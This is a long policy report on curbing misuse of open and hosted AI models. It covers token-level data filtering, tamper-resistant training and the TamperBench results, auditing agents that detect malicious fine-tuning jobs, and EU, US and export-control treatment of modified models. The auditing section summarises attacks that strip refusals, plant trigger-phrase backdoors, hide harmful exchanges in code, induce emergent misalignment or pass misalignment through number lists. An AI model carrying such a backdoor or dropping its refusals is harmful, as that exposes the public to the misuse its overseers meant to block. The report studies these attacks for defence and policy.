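Removing whole documents from training data wastes a lot of good text. A long article on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document-level filter must keep or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

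At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other sciences. An attacker needed up to 13 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the missing knowledge as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

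Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are far larger than those tested. But larger models also needed less retraining to recover, as a proportion of the computing used in their original training. Medicine is also a huge subject, so the results of removing it may not predict how well filtering would remove a few dangerous techniques from a model that still knows the surrounding science.

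### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss appear to be evidence against filtering training data. Wallace and colleagues report that the company cut several biology datasets by about half before training the model. They then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data didn't have the same cut, to stop refusing requests. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had no substantial effect.

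The most likely reason is that removing half of the relevant documents can still leave many. If 200 documents explain a technique and the developer drops 100, the model still trains on the other 100. Even stray mentions can be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted on English web pages. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document with two listed terms, which left far fewer documents to learn from.

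The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured recall of specialised facts. OpenAI also tested practical skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which a strong model may be able to do using general knowledge of biology. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI tested is also about 17 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering.

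OpenAI's comparison was less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's two models could differ in many ways besides the biology data, and one of those differences might have hidden a small effect. The *Deep Ignorance* models had the same design and amount of training, so that study is better evidence that filtering can work. The gpt-oss result is a warning that a developer can filter some data and get almost no benefit.

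### Skills that come from ordinary data

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers who had filtered toxic text from training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick.

Surveillance and fraud mostly rely on skills that a model learns from all parts of its training data. A model can learn to compare faces from wedding pictures, news photographs and film stills, and without those images it would struggle to describe a family photograph. It learns to recognise places from captions, shopfronts and road signs, which a blind user might want it to read aloud. It learns persuasive writing from charity appeals, advertisements and love letters, and no list of keywords would separate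 a romance scammer's message from a sincere one.

An attacker would also have no trouble finding the data to restore such skills. Retraining a filtered model in weapons-related biology takes expert text, but a fraudster can copy a victim's photographs from social media, and an army has its own drone footage.

Cybersecurity probably falls in between. A developer could remove published exploits from the training data, but a model that can program and read technical manuals may be able to work out much of what is missing. Removing the manuals as well would make the model worse at programming.

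### Making harmful tuning slow or costly

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to train away. The developer does this by rehearsing the attack. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process many times. The aim is roughly

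$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta) + \lambda\, H\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for its errors on ordinary tasks, A(θ) for the weights after the rehearsed attack, and H for how harmful the model is with those weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on resistance and less on usefulness. The difficulty is that A can cover only certain attacks of limited length, while a real attacker can choose a different one or continue for longer.

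These methods have performed much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a 2025 review which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers ran the attacks, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* tests all the methods in the same way. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which were harmless fine-tuning of the kind that weakens refusals by accident. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they might have counted models that comply with every request but are too damaged to give useful answers. They scored harm from 0 to 1, with higher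 scores for answers that were specific and convincing.

Each of the 21 models exceeded a harm score of 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. The ordinary version reached 0.88. A defence called TAR lowered this by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on general knowledge before it was attacked, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's general knowledge, but its harm score still reached 0.87.

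The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, about the level of random guessing, but malicious tuning still worked.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 fine-tuning steps and few harmful examples. After the team adjusted a defence called Booster to resist this attack, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. This might help a company avoid damaging its chatbot's refusals by accident, but it wouldn't help against someone who wants to remove them, because that person can train for more than 64 steps.

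Most of the models tested had 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models might be more resistant, though in early tests two models with 32 and 70 billion weights, without added defences, were about as easy to alter. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences which leave harmful knowledge in a model can also fail against simpler attacks without fine-tuning. *TamperBench* focused on refusals and didn't test models that had never learned the dangerous material, so its results aren't evidence against data filtering.

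### Auditing a customer's fine-tuning job

A company that fine-tunes hosted models for customers can scan the training examples for harmful content and test each finished model with dangerous questions before giving the customer access. An attacker may pass both checks by using examples that look harmless individually but train the model to misbehave only when prompted in a particular way.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent to detect harmful fine-tuning jobs. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples and put the same questions to the original and fine-tuned models. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to suspected attacks, and write small programs. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

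The researchers tried it on eight attacks from earlier research, all of which worked on OpenAI's models and got past ordinary content filters:

- Two trained the model to drop its refusals when it received a certain instruction.
- Two taught it to exchange harmful messages in code.
- One hid a little harmful data in a large harmless dataset.
- Two used insecure programming examples to cause emergent misalignment, in one case only when a trigger phrase appeared.
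- One used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, which can pass on its bad behaviour although the numbers look meaningless.

They added five legitimate jobs, including one on proteins, one in the Kashmiri language and one that used insecure code as teaching material.

The agent audited every job 20 times. With all its tools, and a threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected the attack in 56.2 per cent of the audits of malicious jobs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the standard test of harmful requests alone. It detected every attack at least some of the time, but the number lists were the hardest to detect. In one audit, the agent worked out a secret code from the training examples and used it to ask a dangerous question. The original model did not understand the question, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

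The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five legitimate jobs. The rate among thousands of real customers could be several times higher or lower. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2 per cent. Pooling ten audits of the same job, with only two of the tools, detected 49.4 per cent of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit, but it takes at least ten times as much work.

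Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. Harmless fine-tuning had weakened the Kashmiri model's refusals, so it occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully. The customer had done nothing wrong, but a provider might still want to repair the model before releasing it.

### Why a 1 per cent error rate is a problem

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 20 of them are malicious. At the rates in the study, the agent would catch 11 of the 20 and miss nine. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,980 legitimate jobs. Because malicious jobs are so rare, about nine in ten flagged jobs would be legitimate.

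Setting the agent to flag customers more readily would hardly help. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detected 60.1 per cent of attacks, so the provider would catch 12 attackers instead of 11 but flag about 500 innocent customers instead of 100.

A provider that cancelled every flagged job would therefore mostly turn away honest customers. But at an hour per job, one person could check all 111 flagged jobs in less than three weeks, and the provider could hold back the models in the meantime. It could also monitor how customers use the models that passed, and check customers' identities to make it harder for a rejected attacker to try again under another name.

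Human reviewers would have more trouble with fine-tuning jobs that are dangerous only because of who ordered them. The agent looks for models that have started giving harmful answers, but a model fine-tuned to match faces may still refuse all 330 harmful requests. A fraudster who wants a model that writes like a particular bank can submit the bank's real letters as training data. To catch these customers, the provider has to ask what the model is for and check later whether the answer was true.

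### What developers do now

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes five current practices. Developers filter pre-training data, use later training to make models safer, monitor use, control access, and evaluate models before deployment. The survey covers extreme misuse by people who don't work for a state, particularly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, has a similar focus. Neither report is evidence that developers take as much care over stalking, fraud or military targeting.

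Developers combine these practices because each one fails sometimes. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well each practice works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published about data filtering and found no precise account of what any developer had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

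Publishing a model's weights rules out monitoring and access control, as well as some defences that Hossain and colleagues describe for fine-tuning services. Those defences, such as mixing safety examples into a customer's training data or repairing the model afterwards, require the provider to run the training itself.

| Defence | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training data | Still works after download, mainly for specialised knowledge | Works, and the provider can supply the missing knowledge to trusted users |
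| Tamper-resistant training | Designed for this case, but fails against strong attacks | May reduce accidental damage from customers' fine-tuning |
| Adding safety examples or repairing the model | Nobody can require it | The provider can do it for every job |
| Auditing fine-tuning jobs | Impossible on private computers | Catches some attacks, with false alarms that people need to check |

A developer worried about biological weapons can therefore filter its training data thoroughly and have some reason to think the protection will last after the model is released. For face matching or fraud, it has no comparable way to protect a model that anyone can download. It can either keep the model on its own servers and check who uses it, or publish the weights and accept that other people will adapt them.

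## When does the law treat a modified model as a new product?

When someone adapts another company's model, lawmakers have to decide which of them is responsible for the result. If the law treated every modified model as a new product, a school that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own timetable might have to file the same paperwork as Meta. But if modified models never counted as new products, a company could turn a general model into a police tool and leave every legal duty with the original developer, even if that developer didn't know the tool existed.

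Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, someone who modifies a model or an AI system (a finished product built on a model) can take on a developer's duties. For models, this depends mostly on how much computing the modification used, and for systems it depends on what the system is for.

### The one-third rule

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act states that one model can be fine-tuned into another, but doesn't specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk,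 which is the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. A model normally has to exceed 10²⁵ or 10²³ FLOP, respectively, to fall into those categories, so the substitute is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the real figure.

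Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the rule applies only to modifications by others, so fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. GPT-6 Cyber would therefore probably count as a later stage in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle, with OpenAI responsible for both. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the Commission thinks that control over the weights may help determine whether the customer or the provider counts as having modified the model.

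### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four to work out how the weight should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Someone else then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred novels.

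| | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning uses 50,000 times less compute than the threshold. Even with the substitute figure of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would be about 7,000 times below. When the fine-tuning is compared with the original training, the number of weights cancels out, so the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Training a LoRA adapter would take even less compute, because it doesn't require calculating changes to the frozen weights.

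Nearly every harmful specialisation described so far falls well below this line. If ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total the 100 million tokens in the example. The adapters that copy one person's face and the retraining that removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals were also tiny by comparison. The adversary that OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss is a possible exception, because its budget could cover a third of that model's estimated training cost. However, such an adversary is unlikely to submit the required documentation to EU regulators.

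The Commission also doesn't require modifiers who fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, to count the computing that trained the stronger model. The modified model could therefore gain a lot of ability from very little counted computing.

### The case for a high line

The European Commission did not intend the rule to cover most fine-tuning. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It adds on its FAQ page that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. The threshold would have to be as low as 1/150,000 of the original computing to cover the example. A threshold that low would also cover a hospital that fine-tuned the same model on the same amount of text to summarise patients' notes, because the amount of computing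 depends on the size of the job, not its subject.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this trade-off in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They worry that direct rules would cover a huge and varied group, from individuals to large corporations, and hurt small companies most. They also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused the harm. The later counts of sexual deepfakes and the adapters used to make them have strengthened the evidence of harm from modified image models, but much less so for other kinds of model.

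Lowering the threshold would also have a limited effect. A modifier who crosses it must document the changes, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the new training data. Most of the documentation duties do not apply if the modifier releases the model under a free and open-source licence. None of these duties includes checking whether the model helps stalkers. The modifier must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but only if the original model has systemic risk.

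The original developer keeps some responsibility for modifications below the one-third threshold. The Commission argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that it should consider smaller ones. This is a good reason to require tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, and Williams and colleagues expect such duties on original developers to be necessary. But the duty to assess risk applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 8-billion-weight model was trained with about a fourteenth of that, so neither its developer nor the person who fine-tuned it would normally have this duty.

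### A new purpose, with or without new training

The Act's other route has no computing threshold. Under Article 25, someone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system already on the market, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system. So does someone who substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk, or sells it under their own name. The duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, measuring accuracy and designing the system so that people can oversee it.

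The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main areas where systems can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine. Suppose a company sells a program that summarises documents, and a recruitment agency resells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. The agency could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed only the instructions and not the weights.

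This route can therefore cover tools that the one-third rule misses, but its duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas above and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but if it is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use a high-risk system for several years before these duties apply.

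The Omnibus also spelled out that the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and provide access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a small company whose customer ignores its terms, but it also gives every provider a reason to add that restriction. The customer would then have to prove the system's safety without help from the people who know it best.

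The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how it would classify general systems that could serve high-risk uses even without modification. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, these systems would count as high-risk unless providers consistently excluded high-risk uses in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. The consistency requirement is useful because it would stop a seller from avoiding the classification by prohibiting police use in its terms while advertising to police forces.

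Purpose is easiest to establish for finished products. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act's definition of a substantial modification partly depends on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the Act doesn't clearly define a model, which leaves doubt about when a modified model is new and who its provider is. The Act's list of high-risk areas is also an incomplete guide to misuse. It has no heading for fraud, presumably because nobody would seek approval for a system meant to commit it.

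### Bans and the military exclusion

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices regardless of the computing they use. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. One prohibits collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build a face-recognition database.

The Omnibus added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider breaks the rules by supplying a system meant to generate such material, or a general system that predictably produces it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. A professional user breaks them only by using a system for that purpose.

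The phrase about modification matters for open-weight image models. A developer with good safeguards probably isn't responsible if someone has to retrain the model before it will undress people. But once one person has shared an adapter, others can load it in a few clicks, and Article 5 doesn't specify whether that counts as significant modification. It is also unclear how the ban applies to the person who uploaded the adapter, because the ban covers AI systems and an adapter is only one part of a system. The European Parliament and Council did expect open releases to affect what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse.

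The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so it wouldn't cover a man at home who makes such pictures of a colleague. Criminal law has to deal with him, as it does with fraudsters and stalkers. It can also apply to the model itself. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it an offence to possess AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. An offence like that depends on what someone adapted the model to do, and one evening's training on a home computer could be enough to commit it.

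Article 2 of the Act excludes systems that someone supplies or uses, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European contractor could fine-tune an open-weight model to propose military targets, and the Act would not apply to the resulting system. If the contractor also sold the system to border police, the Act would apply to that use. The company that released the original model for general use would still have its own duties under the Act.

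### The American definitions

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by its capabilities. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model also qualified if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, and built-in safeguards didn't exempt it.

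That wording fits what researchers have since learned about fine-tuning better than the one-third rule does. It makes the developer consider what other people could turn the model into, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. But it didn't define "easily", and its minimum size excluded small models that people can adapt at home.

The order also required developers to report to the government on models above interim computing thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards these thresholds. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that such thresholds ignored models tailored to one military task, which can do that task better than larger general models. President Trump revoked the order in January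 2025.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as those used in the original training, according to Davis Polk. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the Act's total includes any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

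Adding the two amounts gives different results from the EU's one-third rule. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ crosses the American threshold, but the company used only a sixth of the original computing, so it stays below the EU's threshold for modifiers. The EU uses a running total to decide which models have systemic risk, but not to decide who becomes a provider.

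Because the threshold applies to a running total, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train is still above 10²⁶ after an afternoon of fine-tuning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a model above that threshold. Read literally, this definition might include someone who only fine-tuned the model briefly, though a court could decide that this doesn't amount to training it.

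Few people who modify models in harmful ways would have many obligations under either law. California reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. New York also requires only large developers to publish safety protocols. Training the 8-billion-weight model took about 1/139 of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens adds very little.

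Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation from a frontier model. The March 2026 amendment removed this provision, which would have been one of the few rules to cover a small model trained using a large one.

### Compute, capability, purpose and data

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion for regulating modifiers should track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and avoid covering too many people. None of the four main legal tests meets all of these conditions.

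| Test | How easy is it to apply? | What might it miss? | What harmless work might it catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fairly easy, from training records | Cheap fine-tuning | Large projects, such as adding new languages |
| Capability | Requires testing before and after | Skills that nobody tests | Useful tools with the same skill |
| Purpose | Easy if the seller is honest | Hidden uses and unlisted ones | Low-risk products in a listed area |
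| Training data | Requires access to the data | Skills learned from ordinary data | Research that uses the same data |

Suppose a start-up takes a picture-reading version of the 8-billion-weight model from the worked example and fine-tunes it to work out where photographs were taken. It trains the model on 100 million tokens, including image tokens.

The compute is again 50,000 times below the EU's line. The Commission also normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images from text or video from text, so a tool like PIGEON, which outputs coordinates, would be unlikely to qualify. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who made a model so specialised that it lost its other skills might therefore take it out of the rules for general-purpose models.

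A capability test would compare the two versions on the same photographs. If the original placed 10 per cent within 1 km of the right spot and the new version placed 40 per cent, the change would be hard to dismiss. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing either the models' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions, but they leave the threshold to policymakers. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat hosted models that can already locate ordinary photographs without fine-tuning. The improvement from 10 to 40 per cent probably wouldn't have counted under the 2023 American definition, because finding a house is very different from the examples it gave.

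A purpose test gives different answers for the same weights, depending on the customer.

| Customer and use | Likely position under the AI Act from December 2027 |
|---|---|
| A newspaper checks pictures from a war | Not high-risk |
| A police force traces a suspect's movements through his photographs | Probably high-risk |
| An army uses a version made only for finding artillery | Excluded |
| A man looks for his former wife's new home | No duties for him under the Act, but other laws may apply |

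The police case is probably high-risk because EU data protection law counts automated analysis of a person's movements as profiling. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, says that a system in one of the listed areas can't use the exceptions for low-risk tasks if it profiles people. A tool that only located a single unidentified landscape might not be high-risk. The purpose test draws the right distinctions here, but the start-up may not know if a customer is using its tool to find his former wife.

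A data test would depend on what the start-up trained the model on. Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to restrict personal data would matter if the pictures were selfies from social media, but much less if they showed empty roads, even though the two resulting models might be equally good at finding a house. The data test works better when dangerous skills require unusual training material, which is why the 2023 order could set a threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than its general one. Williams and colleagues mention a more direct version, a ban on fine-tuning models with data about weapons of mass destruction. Regulators could enforce this ban against a company that keeps records, but not easily against someone training a model at home.

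A law works best when it uses a system's purpose to decide who has duties, then requires those people to measure the system's capabilities. The EU's high-risk rules already follow roughly this pattern. From December 2027, the start-up would have to show how accurate its tool was before selling it to police to track suspects, while the newspaper could keep checking its pictures without filing any paperwork.

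## Can export controls reach models that anyone can modify?

If the start-up with the photo-location tool were American and its customer were a foreign intelligence service, export controls might apply. Cremean (2026) defines these as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. They work best on goods that must be physically shipped, such as machine tools. Model weights can cross a border in minutes, and once they are public, people can get a copy without going through an exporter.

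### Lists, end uses and published files

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports mainly through a list of items, each with a code and a technical description. BIS created entry 4E091 for model weights, with the 4 standing for computers and the E for technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination and the buyer.

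Many entries cover items "specially designed" for a listed purpose. Roughly, an item qualifies if its development gave it the properties that produce the controlled function, or if it is a part or program for use with a listed item. An ordinary bolt doesn't qualify just because someone puts it in a radar. Most items designed for armed forces fall under a separate munitions list.

BIS also controls some exports because of what the buyer will do with them, such as military intelligence work, even if the item isn't on the list. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. But material that anyone can freely obtain generally falls outside the rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception to the free access to information that the First Amendment protects.

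Suppose an American company downloads a published model that describes pictures, and trains a LoRA adapter on drone footage so that the model recognises artillery. Foreign armies can already download the civilian base model, but the military skill comes from the adapter, which is much smaller.

"Specially designed" fits this adapter quite well because the company trained it for one job, but the term only matters if an entry on a control list describes that job. It fits less well if the adapter finds any large vehicle seen from above, since a farmer could use it to count tractors. An end-use control could cover a sale to a foreign army if the company knows who is buying. If the company posts the adapter online instead, the exception for published material may cover the adapter as well as the base model.

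### What the encryption rules do about small additions

Export law already controls some small additions to products, as well as the products themselves. The encryption entries, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cover products that keep data secret with strong encryption, for example with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. They also cover a "cryptographic activation token", which turns an uncontrolled product into a controlled one by switching on its encryption. The token needs its own licence. Lawmakers could treat an adapter the same way if it gave an uncontrolled model a controlled ability.

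The main export-control entry for encryption also covers products whose encryption is switched off, unless a secure lock keeps the user from turning it on. A radio with strong encryption hidden in a menu is therefore covered. By the same reasoning, a published model's refusals wouldn't count as a lock, because anyone can modify the model.

The comparison with encryption is less useful when someone has to measure the ability. An engineer can look up the length of a key, but a test of what an adapter adds gives a score instead of a yes or no. The encryption rules can also make exceptions for products with an obvious main function, which a general-purpose model lacks. For example, BIS says the main entry doesn't cover an exercise bike with a built-in web browser, even though the browser encrypts data.

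Export controls on intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run, are another precedent. BIS controls technology for developing this software, but not when people share the technology for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The hospital's tester can therefore send a foreign software maker the details of a flaw, while someone selling an exploit for the same flaw to a spy agency may need a licence. This works because the sender knows who will receive the information and why, whereas a developer that publishes a security model doesn't know who will download it or what they will use it for.

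### The January 2025 rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the rule affected no existing model. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send such weights anywhere except 18 partner countries. The rule placed no new limits on customers abroad using the models through an API.

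BIS did not control open-weight models because it knew of none above the threshold and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". As examples of those benefits, it mentioned small groups that study safety and small companies that had built many of the leading translation apps on open models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal its weights when they could download better ones. Each stronger open release from any country could therefore have raised the level at which the control began.

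The rule also covered fine-tuning. A closed model made from an open one stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's explanatory text gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

| Additional training | Total | Licence needed to send the weights abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No, because the total is below 10²⁶ |
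| 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | No, because the addition is too small |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, unless the company publishes the weights or a partner-country exception applies |

Like the EU's one-third rule, this limit was far above the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning. Training the 8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about five million times less compute than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS intended this, to avoid burdening people who adapt open models for useful work, but fine-tuning for military use would have been just as exempt.

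BIS was stricter than the EU about distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also secret, the developer had to count the operations used to train it too. A small model that learned mainly from a large closed one could have crossed the threshold. But if someone fine-tuned an open model on a few thousand of another model's answers, those answers would have accounted for well under a tenth of its total training.

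The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so it was never tested in practice. In August, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, suggested that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the letter told it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality,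 so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

In its 2025 rule, BIS controlled weights but not API access, treated partner countries more leniently, and exempted foreign employees of American companies. The new order did almost the reverse. It restricted access to models whose weights never left Anthropic's servers, and it applied to a British engineer in Anthropic's office.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the two accounts of what prompted it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had got past Fable's safeguards. He said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" workable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about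 these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. That is hard to explain if the problem was Fable's capabilities, but easier if its safeguards were unusually weak. The order also came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

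The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the safeguards were a concession, so the order may have succeeded in pressuring one company even if it failed as a lasting control.

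### Is a prompt an export?

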